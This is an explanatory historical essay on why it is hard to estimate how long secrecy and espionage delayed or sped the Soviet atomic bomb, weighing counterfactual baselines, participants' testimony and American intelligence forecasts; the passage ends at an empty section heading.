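# Why it is hard to estimate how long secrecy delayed weapons programs

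## What an estimate of delay compares

Governments that build nuclear weapons keep much of what they learn secret, partly because a rival that has to work everything out alone should take longer to get a bomb. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein said the most charitable case for nuclear secrecy is that it may slow other countries down even if it stops none of them. He doubted that it stops any, because countries have seldom succeeded or failed because of information that somebody could write down. The claim that secrecy slows countries down is weaker, but it needs its own evidence. A similar question applies to the safeguards on AI models, which may slow a determined misuser without stopping one.

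The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case. The United States, with Britain and Canada, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War in a secret program, the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies worked inside it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

The Soviet test came earlier than Washington expected but later than Moscow had planned. A US intelligence memorandum of 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and Steury (2005) found in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the CIA repeated that date five days before the test. Soviet planners had first spoken of 1947, and a decree that Stalin signed in June 1946, the USSR Council of Ministers' *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), ordered a plutonium bomb ready for state tests by 1 January 1948. David Holloway,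 a historian of the Soviet project, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the Americans were shocked at the speed of a project that its own managers thought "well behind schedule".

So the explosion came nearly four years earlier than the CIA had predicted and about two years later than the Soviets had expected. Neither gap measures the effect of secrecy, because the first is the CIA's error and the second mostly reflects Soviet optimism.

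### The Soviet project in outline

A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, as the German army approached the city, and nobody acted on it. Stalin ordered uranium research to resume on 28 September 1942. According to Chernyshev (2025), the Academy of Sciences set up Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow on 12 April 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who became the project's scientific head. The project stayed small, and Holloway estimates that about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, worked on the bomb in early 1945. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash program under a Special Committee run by the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria. KB-11, a bureau to design the weapon, followed in April 1946. Kurchatov's team started the first experimental reactor, F-1, on 25 December 1946. The first production reactor,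 which made plutonium for the bomb at a site in the Urals, started operating in June 1948, and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel opened that December. The plutonium parts were ready in August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction.

### Delay and its missing date

A delay is the difference between the date a program reached some event and the date it would have reached that event without the secrecy measure being studied. The second date is counterfactual, so nobody observed it. Historians can use archives to find the exact day the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, but not the day it would have tested one if the Americans had published everything.

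A forecast or a plan can't stand in for the missing date, which is when the test would have happened without secrecy. The CIA's analysts were trying to predict when the test would actually happen, with secrecy in force. If they had been exactly right, the gap between forecast and test would have been zero, however long secrecy had delayed the test.

Espionage adds a further complication. American secrecy was real but it leaked, so there are two imaginary histories to compare with the actual one. In one of them the Americans kept no secrets. In the other they kept them perfectly. Take an invented program that would have tested a bomb in 1950 had all the relevant knowledge been open, that in fact tested one in 1952, and that would have needed until 1955 had nothing leaked:

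```
1950                1952                          1955
no secrecy          what happened                 secrecy, no leaks
|-------------------|-----------------------------|
  delay secrecy       time saved by espionage:
  bought: 2 years     3 years

|-------------------------------------------------|
  delay perfect secrecy would have bought: 5 years
```

The delay that secrecy actually bought runs from the open history to the real one. The time saved by espionage runs from the real history to the leakproof one: it is how much earlier the program reached the event because some secrets got out. Add them and the result is the delay that perfect secrecy would have bought. With O, A and P for the open, actual and leakproof dates:

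P − O = (A − O) + (P − A)

Only A is known. People who discuss the Soviet bomb usually argue about P − A, because spies make good witnesses and good stories. It is then easy to slide from "espionage saved them three years" to "secrecy delayed them three years". By the identity, if spies saved three years, perfect secrecy would have delayed the program by at least three, assuming that openness would have helped it at least as much as the leaks did. But the figure doesn't show how much delay the actual, leaky secrecy caused. If the open date in the example were 1952 instead of 1950, espionage would still have saved three years, but secrecy would have caused no delay, because the leaks would have offset its entire effect.

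The open history also needs a starting date. In its review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, Physics World picks out one version, in which nuclear secrecy ended with the first atomic bombings. That version keeps wartime secrecy and removes what came later. It is a different comparison from a history in which physicists never stopped publishing, or one in which they stopped sooner. An example from Holloway shows how much the date could matter. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published a paper on how to calculate a critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, and later recalled wondering whether to publish it. The paper underlay the 1940 memorandum in which Peierls and Otto Frisch showed that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper and arrived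 at ten kilograms in 1941, before the German invasion halted their work. The paper was available to them in a library journal, so no estimate of the delay caused by wartime secrecy should include it.

Officials at the time once tried to estimate directly how much delay a piece of secrecy provided. In March 1946, a State Department committee and its advisers considered the effect of disclosing some technical information, which negotiating international control would have required. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, estimated that if a country could develop atomic weapons within five years, the disclosure might shorten that period "by as much as a year".

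This is a rare estimate of the right kind, because it compares a history in which a secret is kept with one in which it is released. But it covers only what the negotiators would have had to reveal, gives an upper figure, and assumes a country that already has the industry, scientists and raw materials. The Soviet Union in 1945, for example, did not know where its uranium would come from. The official release of information would also have been of little use to a government that had already stolen it.

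### What "getting the bomb" means

All the dates in the comparison must be for the same event, or milestone, and a nuclear program has many possible milestones. Gordin calls this the problem of specification in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Americans who said in the late 1940s that the Soviets were "five years" from a bomb might have meant five years from knowing how to make one, or from a working reactor, a first test, a sizable stockpile, or a weapon that could reach American cities. Most did not say which, so they could keep repeating the number in good conscience.

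The estimated delay depends on the milestone chosen, even within a single Soviet document. The 1946 decree ordered a plutonium bomb by January 1948 and a uranium bomb by June 1948. The plutonium bomb was twenty months late. Enriching uranium proved harder, and the Soviets first tested a charge using enriched uranium in 1951, some three years after the date in the decree. A usable arsenal is a separate milestone. Reed and Kramish (1996), in *Trinity at Dubna*, report that the factory for producing bombs in series was finished in December 1951, when Khariton accepted its first three weapons. The American monopoly on atomic explosions ended in 1949, but someone interested in the balance of forces may want a date two or more years later. Secrecy might well have delayed one of these milestones and not the other.

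### Why saving a step may save no time

In a large project, some steps have to wait for others. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, sets the finishing date. A step off that path has slack, so it can slip for a while without delaying the project.

A plutonium bomb has two main branches. On one, workers mine ore, refine it into metal, run a reactor, extract the plutonium and shape it. On the other, physicists and engineers design and test the device that will compress the plutonium. The branches meet at final assembly. If materials take *m* months, design takes *d* and assembly takes *a*, the project takes

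max(*m*, *d*) + *a*

Suppose that producing the materials takes 48 months, designing the bomb at the same time takes 36, and assembly then takes 2. The bomb is ready after 50 months. If a spy delivers drawings that cut the design work to 24 months, the designers finish a year sooner, but the bomb is still ready after 50 months because assembly has to wait for the plutonium.

Next suppose that the same country finds a rich store of ore, which shortens its materials branch to 30 months. Without the drawings, the bomb now takes 38 months because design is the longer branch. With them, it takes 32. The drawings now save six months, though they saved no time before the ore was found. How much delay a secret causes therefore also depends on everything else the program lacks.

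A project's binding constraint is the shortage or step that sets its finishing date. While it binds, easing anything else does not bring that date forward. Chernyshev argues that a decision to speed up the Soviet project before August 1945 would hardly have brought the bomb forward, because the country had almost no uranium. If so, some of the information that wartime secrecy protected could perhaps also have reached the project later without delaying the bomb. Yet Chernyshev also calls the role of intelligence between 1941 and 1945 "paramount". The two claims are consistent only if the early intelligence helped the project later, and it may have. After learning in 1943 that the Americans had a working reactor, Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium, which shaped everything the project built after the war.

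Secret information can help with the supply of plutonium as well as with the design branch. Reed and Kramish mention that intelligence sources warned Kurchatov about xenon poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut down a reactor used to make plutonium. Estimating what a secret was worth therefore requires knowing which branch it helped.

### Secrecy and materials control

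A country can slow a rival by withholding information or, through materials control, by withholding physical things such as ore and equipment. Manhattan Project scientists already treated the two separately in June 1945. Their "Franck Report" argued that secrecy could not protect the United States "for more than a few years", then considered a monopoly on raw materials. It rejected that too, judging it very unlikely that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land would have no large uranium deposits. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was more hopeful about materials. According to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, he argued after the war for controls aimed more at materials than at knowledge.

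The United States used both secrecy and control of materials. An Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, bought up foreign uranium, and Gordin writes that it held 97 percent of the world's known supply and significantly hampered the Soviet project. Any delay from the ore shortage was due to materials control, geology, and the lack of proper prospecting before the war. It is easy to attribute that delay to secrecy by mistake, because both policies had the same purpose and ran during the same years.

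One cause of delay can also mask the effect of another. In the invented program above, keeping the drawings secret added no delay while ore was scarce, but it would have delayed the program by six months if ore had been plentiful. An observer who saw only the history with scarce ore might conclude that secrecy was useless, although it had no effect only because the shortage was already holding the program back.

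### Three difficulties with the evidence

The first difficulty is the one just described: other constraints were at work, and they decide whether a secret was worth years or nothing.

Causes that occur together are also hard to separate. Between May and August 1945, Soviet teams shipped home uranium they had found in Germany, the bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb worked, the US government published an official technical history of the Manhattan Project (the Smyth Report), and Stalin gave the bomb top priority for the country's resources. That same year, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet project sped up enormously afterwards. Any of these events could have contributed, and there is no comparable project that had the uranium and the crash program but not Fuchs's information.

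The people best placed to say how much time espionage saved were the scientists who used the stolen material and the officers who stole it, and both had reputations at stake. Later writers can have a stake too. Chernyshev works at the Russian weapons laboratory that grew out of KB-11 and was writing for the nuclear industry's eightieth anniversary. The main dates in Chernyshev's account match those of Reed and Kramish, two American veterans of nuclear weapons work. But a member of the laboratory had good reason to prefer the account's conclusion that the Soviet Union's own efforts mattered most from 1946 on.

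## What participants and officials said about the time saved

People who had handled the stolen secrets or investigated their loss estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union anywhere from about one year to three. None of them was estimating the delay that secrecy itself caused.

### The Joint Committee's 18 months

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, gave an early official figure. The staff concluded that four men had advanced the Soviet program "by 18 months", which they called a minimum, and gave no upper figure. They ranked Fuchs far above the other three. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist, had worked on reactors in Canada. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in the same Canadian project, had given a Soviet officer uranium samples and a written report. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos,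 had supplied sketches of his work and a diagram of the bomb.

The staff reasoned from American experience. During the war the United States had built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process. One process, gaseous diffusion, proved far better than the others, and Fuchs had worked on it. The Soviets could therefore avoid the inferior methods, and the staff thought that the spies had spared them similar false starts with reactors and bomb design. To estimate the time saved, they imagined the American project getting the same help. If the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets learned from spies by the end of 1945, they wrote, its program would probably have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. They did not calculate this figure by adding up the time lost to particular mistakes.

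The comparison only works if knowledge would have saved both countries about the same amount of time. The wartime American project had money, industry and access to ore. The Soviet project in 1945 was short of uranium, so some of the knowledge may have sped up work that would have had to wait for uranium anyway. In that case the Soviets saved less than 18 months. Alternatively, they might have saved more, because a poorer country would have found it harder to build three plants and discard two.

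The enrichment plant example also has little to do with the 1949 test, because that bomb used plutonium. Knowing about gaseous diffusion could have helped the Soviets make enriched-uranium bombs later, or build up a stockpile sooner. The staff may well have meant something like this, since they wrote of the "program" and of the Soviet ability to mount an atomic offensive. If so, adding their 18 months to August 1949 doesn't give the date when an unaided Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb.

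Some of what the spies delivered also became public. The Smyth Report of August 1945 described the American approaches to separating uranium isotopes, and the Soviets would have had it without spies. Espionage saved time only where spies delivered information that the report left out, or delivered its contents early enough to make a difference.

The weakest step is including Pontecorvo among the four. The staff did not know whether he had ever spied. He disappeared behind the Iron Curtain with his family in September 1950, and they assumed that Moscow had everything he knew by 1951. They therefore wrote that the consequences were the same whether or not he had been an agent earlier. That assumption is sensible for a government estimating what its rival knows now, but what he brought in 1950 could not have hastened a bomb that the Soviets had already tested.

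The staff considered it possible that Pontecorvo had been sending reactor data since 1943. If so, he might have mattered a great deal, because Fuchs, they noted, knew more about enriching uranium than about the reactors that make plutonium. An important part of the estimate therefore depends on whether Pontecorvo sent that data, which the staff could not determine. Their imagined American project does not settle the question, because it receives only what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945.

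The committee's staff wrote that no known atomic spying had succeeded against the United States since mid-1946, when Congress passed the law that created the committee. The losses they described were either wartime or British, so a large estimate of the time saved did not embarrass the committee. This doesn't show that the staff inflated the estimate, but they had little reason to look for grounds to lower it.

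Gordon Dean chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American program, and gave a similar figure at about the same time. Thomas Powers, in The New York Review of Books, quotes Dean telling a congressional committee that it would not be "too extreme a position" to say that Fuchs had advanced the Soviets by one to two years. Dean was speaking of Fuchs alone, and he was describing a position others could reasonably hold more than making a calculation.

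### Khariton and the intelligence veterans

Soviet authorities had always said that their scientists built the bomb without help from spies. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, retired intelligence officers and physicists began arguing publicly about who deserved the credit. At the end of 1992, a Russian journal printed wartime intelligence papers. In *Dividing the glory of the fathers*, a journalist at the newspaper Izvestia published more material, which Colonel Vladimir Barkovsky of the intelligence services had supplied. Roald Sagdeev, who had directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, thought that former KGB officers wanted "to restore their rightful place in history", according to the American Institute of Physics' *Physicists Refute Charges That Icons Helped Soviets Build Nuclear Bomb* (1994).

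In *The Khariton version* (May 1993), Yulii Khariton, the scientific director of KB-11, and his colleague Yuri Smirnov rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence, not Soviet physicists, had produced the first Soviet bomb. According to *Soviet scientists speak out*, they had also pointed to Soviet nuclear physicists' work before 1941 in a lecture at the Kurchatov Institute, the successor to Laboratory No. 2.

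This dispute was about credit, and resolving it would not have settled how much time the spies saved. Physicists can do nearly all the work on a bomb themselves and still finish two years sooner if they know in advance which design works. Zhang (2023), of Jilin University in China, similarly concludes in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* that the Soviets could have done all the research alone, but would have needed more time and resources.

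At the age of 89, Khariton told Higgins in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* that the stolen American plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years". This is the highest of the estimates, although Khariton was annoyed with the intelligence veterans.

Khariton was in a good position to judge the design work. He received drawings of the American bomb in the summer of 1945, when he and his colleagues were already working on their own design. After Hiroshima they decided to copy the American one first, because it had worked. They had sketches but not all the calculations, so they repeated the calculations, partly to make sure nobody had planted false information.

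In 1951, two years after the first Soviet test, the designers exploded a bomb of their own design. Without the American drawings, this might have been the first Soviet bomb, which gives Khariton's figure a plausible basis. But working alone from the start, they might have finished earlier or later than 1951. Copying the American bomb took them several years, which would have slowed their own design, while the successful test in 1949 must have taught them things that sped it up. Khariton also said that the second bomb was much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. A team in a hurry with nothing to copy might have tested a cruder bomb sooner.

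Khariton worked on the bomb's design and did not run the mines and reactors. The bomb also needed plutonium, so even if a designer correctly estimated that the design would have taken two more years, he could still misjudge when the bomb would have exploded.

Khariton's account is more believable because he was a physicist giving the spies so much credit, against his own interest. He may have had little to lose, though, because the newly published papers already showed how much the Soviets had received. He was angriest about the veterans' claim to the hydrogen bomb, which he insisted Soviet scientists had developed independently, and admitting that they had copied the first bomb made him more convincing on that point. There is good reason to believe him about the copying, but his estimate of two or three years saved is a rough judgment, made in old age, about work done more than four decades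 earlier.

### What Kurchatov wrote during the war

Kurchatov assessed the intelligence as it arrived, years before there was a successful bomb to take credit for. In a wartime letter to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official responsible for the uranium work, he wrote that it allowed Soviet researchers "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's history of the project, quotes the letter and gives Holloway's estimate that the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence.

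Kurchatov praised only some of the material he received. In 1943 he reviewed 286 titles from the United States and marked 39 as having no contents and 10 as too incomplete to use, leaving 237. In April 1945 he reviewed material on the fission of uranium and the design of the plutonium bomb and called it "of great value". The physicist Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos veteran who studied these papers for the American Institute of Physics article, thought the 1945 material probably came from Fuchs.

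Kurchatov had his own reasons to make the intelligence sound impressive. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, describe a report that he sent to Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, on 27 November 1942. In it he both analyzed the foreign material and proposed a special committee, chaired by Molotov, to manage the work. His September 1944 letter to Beria has the same structure. He wrote that he had spent a month studying 3,000 new pages, and that they showed a concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad without precedent in the history of science, but that the situation in the Soviet Union was "completely unsatisfactory". The archivists' note to Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, describes the letter as a plea to Beria for additional backing.

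A scientist who wants more uranium and staff will naturally tell his government that the foreigners are far ahead. Kurchatov also depended on Beria's officers for further intelligence and sent them lists of what he wanted, so he had little reason to belittle what they brought. But exaggeration was dangerous, because he would have had to answer for vouching for false data. According to a KGB officer, Beria suspected from the beginning that the reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into wasting huge resources.

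His rejection of 49 items is more convincing than his general praise, because rejecting them did not help his requests. In his praise, he described steps that his researchers could skip, but he did not estimate how many months this would save. He could hardly have done so in 1943, since nobody yet knew when the ore would arrive or how long the plants would take to build.

### Why honest witnesses could be wrong

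Most of the scientists on the project never learned which of their ideas came from spies, because Kurchatov was not allowed to tell them. Holloway explains in Carnegie Quarterly that Kurchatov instead suggested ideas and promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues then investigated them independently. Someone who spent months on one of these suggestions could later say in good faith that Soviet physicists had worked it out themselves. But they could not know how much time they would have spent on the alternatives that Kurchatov never suggested.

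Even Khariton, who saw the drawings, did not know where they came from. He had not heard of Fuchs until the British arrested Fuchs in 1950. His team had to check the American calculations by repeating them, so they remembered a great deal of hard work. Checking an answer usually takes less time than finding it, but people who only do the checking can't tell from experience how much time they saved.

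Two well-informed people could disagree widely, as a letter from the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa shows. Kapitsa, who sat on the Soviet bomb project's technical council, told Stalin in November 1945 that the secret of the bomb was still unknown and that the information received so far was "insufficient to make the A-bomb". The drawings had reached Khariton that summer. Kapitsa may not have seen them, or may have meant that a drawing is not enough to build from. He also had a reason to play down the information, since he opposed copying the Americans and wanted the Soviet Union to find a cheaper way of its own.

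Intelligence officers, by contrast, knew what they had delivered, but not how many of the documents the physicists could use or whether the physicists already knew what was in them. Even if both groups were honest, the officers would tend to overestimate the time saved and the physicists to underestimate it.

### Sudoplatov's famous spies

Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run a department handling atomic intelligence under Beria, made the most sensational claims. In his 1994 memoir, *Special Tasks*, he wrote that Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard had knowingly shared the most vital information for the first Soviet bomb. Fermi had built the world's first reactor, and Szilard was among the first physicists to foresee the bomb. Sudoplatov also claimed that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had helped the Soviets with a reactor after the war. If he was right, the Soviets had much better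 sources than Fuchs, and had them earlier, which would be a reason to raise every estimate of the time saved.

He did have access to the secrets he described. But he was in his mid-eighties when two American journalists, Jerrold and Leona Schecter, recorded the 20 hours of interviews on which they based the book. He also had a personal stake in the story before the book. He had spent fifteen years in prison after Beria's fall, and in 1982 he appealed to the Communist Party to clear his name, citing atomic information he said he had obtained from Oppenheimer, Fermi and others. The Schecters argued that the party could easily have checked the story, but nobody has shown that it did.

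Sudoplatov's story is wrong on details that others could check. Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow* points out that Szilard, whom Sudoplatov credited with material about his work at Los Alamos, never worked there. Sudoplatov also said that by the end of January 1943 the Soviets had a full report on Fermi's reactor, which first ran in December 1942. Yet in a memo of 3 July 1943, which the Schecters printed in an appendix to Sudoplatov's book, Kurchatov wrote that the Americans might get a reactor running "in the near future". If a report did reach Moscow in January, it had not helped Kurchatov, the person who most needed it, five months later.

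Powers noticed that the accusations lacked details intelligence officers normally remember about a case, such as how they recruited the agent and which documents changed hands when. In 1995 the director of the FBI wrote that the bureau had no credible evidence that any of the four physicists had spied (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Sudoplatov's defenders had a better case about Bohr, at least in that a Soviet physicist did question him in 1945 and bring back his answers. Bohr's son, who was present, said that his father gave away no technical secrets.

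The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, the KGB's successor, denied the book's charges against the physicists, even though the book gave Soviet spies much of the credit. Its first deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, said that no one could simply look at a bomb and copy it, and that Soviet scientists could understand the stolen information only because they were already close to the answers. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* summarizes him as saying that the physicists did "the lion's share of the work".

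Trubnikov's statement seems to go against the service's own interest, which gives it extra weight. But the service may have had another motive for praising Soviet physics, because the praise supported its denial that famous Western scientists had been its agents. Trubnikov was also talking about who did the work, not how much time the information saved. A small share of the information, such as proof that one design was sound, could still have saved a large share of the time.

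### Koval's medal and Seborer's access

In November 2007 Vladimir Putin posthumously made George Koval a Hero of Russia for helping the Soviets develop the atomic bomb. Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family, and returned to the United States as a Soviet military intelligence agent. The US Army drafted him and assigned him to the Manhattan Project. *Russia honors Jewish Cold War spy*, an Associated Press report on Ynet News, said the tribute seemed intended to boost patriotism before the parliamentary elections of 2 December.

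The award is good evidence that Koval was a spy, since the Russian government was in a position to know, but poor evidence of how much he sped up the bomb. The government did not need to measure that before giving him a medal, and nobody was likely to contradict it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, he had left the Red Army as a private in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. His low rank might mean that his superiors thought little of his work at the time, or only that they were keeping it secret.

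Americans have also made claims that go beyond the evidence. In 2019 two historians identified Oscar Seborer, a young army technician, as a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, and the New York Times soon afterwards credited him with "a crucial role" in the Soviets' ability to copy the bomb quickly. Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, examined the laboratory's records of Seborer's jobs in *Oscar Seborer* (2020). He found that Seborer would have known about the circuit that fired the detonators but little about the rest of the bomb, and that no document shows what Seborer stole. Carr compared Seborer's likely value to that of Greenglass and considered Fuchs far more damaging than either.

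### Comparing the figures

Two more estimates came after those of the committee, Dean and Khariton. Jeremy Stone, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), wrote that spies had saved Soviet scientists about two years "according to some estimates", without saying whose. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, estimated that intelligence saved about a year.

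| Who | Time saved | Because of | What came sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy staff, 1951 | at least 18 months | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass | the Soviet atomic program |
| Gordon Dean, early 1950s | 1 to 2 years | Fuchs | not specified |
| Khariton, about 1993 | 2 or 3 years | stolen American plans | the 1949 explosion |
| Stone, 1994 | about 2 years | perhaps ten Western scientists | not specified |
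| Kovalchuk and colleagues, 2025 | about 1 year | all the intelligence | the Soviet bomb |

Averaging these numbers would make little sense because they refer to different leaks and different events. The sources' loyalties don't explain the differences very well. Khariton and the staff of the Kurchatov Institute both had reason to defend the physicists, yet his figure is the highest and theirs is the lowest.

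### Rules for weighing such accounts

Some rules follow from these cases:

- Check the dates before the motives. A secret can speed up only a step that is still unfinished when it arrives. On this test Pontecorvo's flight in 1950 drops out as a cause of the 1949 explosion, however much he knew.
- Look for someone who used the material. Khariton described working from the American drawings. For Seborer there is only a record of what he could have seen, and Koval's medal does not fill the same gap.
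- When a witness makes an admission against interest, believe the fact admitted, but judge any number attached to it separately. Khariton knew that his team had copied a bomb. He had to guess when they would have finished without it.
- Read praise together with the request that comes with it. Kurchatov's 1944 letter was a plea for support, so his list of unusable documents is a better guide to what he thought of the intelligence.
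- Don't treat repetition as confirmation. Dean and the committee's staff were American officials judging largely the same spy cases at about the same time, and Stone's two years could have come from either of them.
- Trust witnesses most about the part of the project they saw. Khariton could speak about design, and a mine director could have spoken about ore. Kurchatov oversaw both and read the intelligence as well, but he died in 1960, three decades before Russians could discuss it openly.

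## Forecasts made before the first Soviet test

Unlike Khariton and the other witnesses, the Americans and British who tried to predict the first Soviet test, in August 1949, had no hindsight and no share of the credit to defend. Some of them also left spying out of their calculations. According to Steury, the CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from their spies in the Manhattan Project.

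Such forecasts might serve as the missing baseline. If an analyst assumed that spies contributed nothing and predicted a Soviet bomb in mid-1953, that date is in effect an estimate of when the Soviets would have had the bomb without leaks. They tested one nearly four years earlier, but that gap measures the time spies saved only if the analyst was right about everything else.

### The main forecasts

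Gordin collected most of the individual American forecasts below, and the British and CIA ones come from Steury. Groves is General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. He and several others gave their forecasts as a number of years, so the table shows that number added to the date of the forecast.

| When | Who | First Soviet bomb | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 1950 with a major effort, 1952–1955 at a peacetime pace | Industry would take longer than the science |
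| October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | 1950–1965 | Depends on effort and on how much security the country gives up |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, to Congress | about 1951 | Many Manhattan Project scientists thought Soviet physicists as able as themselves |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 1960–1965, more likely 1965 | Assumes that the Soviets work in complete secrecy |
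| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | about 1951 | Incentives, talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium |
| By mid-1946 | Soviet planners, with Kurchatov as scientific head | 1947, then January 1948 | A target for the project to meet |
| October 1946 | CIA | 1950–1953 | Soviet science and industry, judged by American experience |
| December 1947 | CIA | not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | The same, with uranium and equipment scarce |
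| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | None recorded |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | by January 1951 | Mainly the shortage of uranium |
| July 1948 to 24 August 1949 | CIA | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | Uranium, American experience and export controls |

Groves gave three different estimates in about two months, partly because he attached different conditions to them. He told the House that the time would depend on how far the country "threw security to the winds". He gave his longest estimate to the Senate, for a Soviet project carried out in complete secrecy. He evidently thought that secrecy slows the country that practices it as well as its rivals. The actual Soviet project combined the all-out effort he assumed in his shortest estimates with the strict secrecy he assumed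 in his longest, and he had given no estimate for that combination.

Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how Groves had also consulted the companies that built and ran his plants. In May 1945 an official at DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, told him that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery in a Moscow ammonia plant pound itself to pieces. On 1 June, four executives gave their views to the committee planning postwar nuclear policy. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would take them at least ten years without American know-how.

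Carpenter's estimate was fairly close. The first Soviet production reactor started three years after he spoke, and the plant to extract its plutonium opened six months after that. Groves's longer estimates make more sense for a country that had to reproduce everything the Americans had built, but the Soviets needed only the plutonium route for their first bomb. Carpenter assumed that the Soviets had the plans and Rafferty assumed that they did not, but the difference between their figures does not show how much time the secrets would have saved, because the two men were talking about different plants.

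In June 1948 Groves published a forecast in the Saturday Evening Post that bears more directly on secrecy. He wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb within ten years even if the United States had sent them its complete blueprints on the day the war with Japan ended. He pointed out that the plans for the Oak Ridge plants alone would weigh more than 230 tons. Hardly anyone else tried to forecast how long the Soviets would take if the Americans gave them their secrets. Groves was badly wrong, because the Soviets built a bomb in four years with only some of that information and would hardly have taken longer with all of it.

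### How the CIA arrived at mid-1953

The CIA's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through scientific papers, but Soviet physicists no longer published anything useful. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) finds that many American estimates relied solely on what had happened in the United States and Germany. The CIA's estimates did include some evidence about the Soviet Union, which the analysts fitted into a calculation with three main parts.

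The analysts first used prewar geological surveys to estimate how much uranium ore the Soviets could mine, and they treated this amount as an upper limit on the whole program. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. Western governments had bought up most of the rich foreign ore, so the analysts did not expect imports to raise the limit much.

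The analysts based their forecast on the pace of the American program. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at most a very small experimental reactor, which put the Soviets about where the Americans had been when their first reactor started on 2 December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb two years and seven and a half months later, on 16 July 1945. Counting the same interval from 1 June 1947 gives mid-January 1950, and the analysts called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb.

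This was only a minimum. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the engineers in charge habitually worked out the shortest time a job could take and then allowed for slippage. By 1948 the minimum was mid-1950 and the most probable date was mid-1953, which allowed three years for slippage. Steury thinks the third part of the calculation, the analysts' faith in export controls, probably explains the late date. In April 1946 the United States had restricted exports of vacuum pumps, which blocked an order from a Soviet trading company in New York. By March 1948 the analysts had concluded that equipment shortages were holding Soviet atomic plants back. Lowenhaupt later doubted that the controls had slowed the program at all, though he was sure they had pushed Soviet industry to make more of its own equipment.

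In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, the CIA admitted that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets might have by 1955 but kept its forecast of mid-1953 for the first test. This was reasonable because one bomb needs much less uranium than a stockpile, but for the same reason a limited supply of ore could not by itself justify such a late date.

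The same memorandum reported that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed by ...". This was probably true, since Stalin had ordered a bomb for January 1948. But it was misleading, because a project could fall well behind Stalin's schedule and still be years ahead of the CIA's forecast.

American experience was a better guide to the date of the first Soviet test than the ore or the export controls. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval between first reactor and first test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. American experience was therefore an excellent guide to this stage of the work, although Steury concludes that it did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet program. The close match may have been luck. The Soviets had less uranium and weaker industry than the Americans, but they started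 with more information, which could have offset those disadvantages.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

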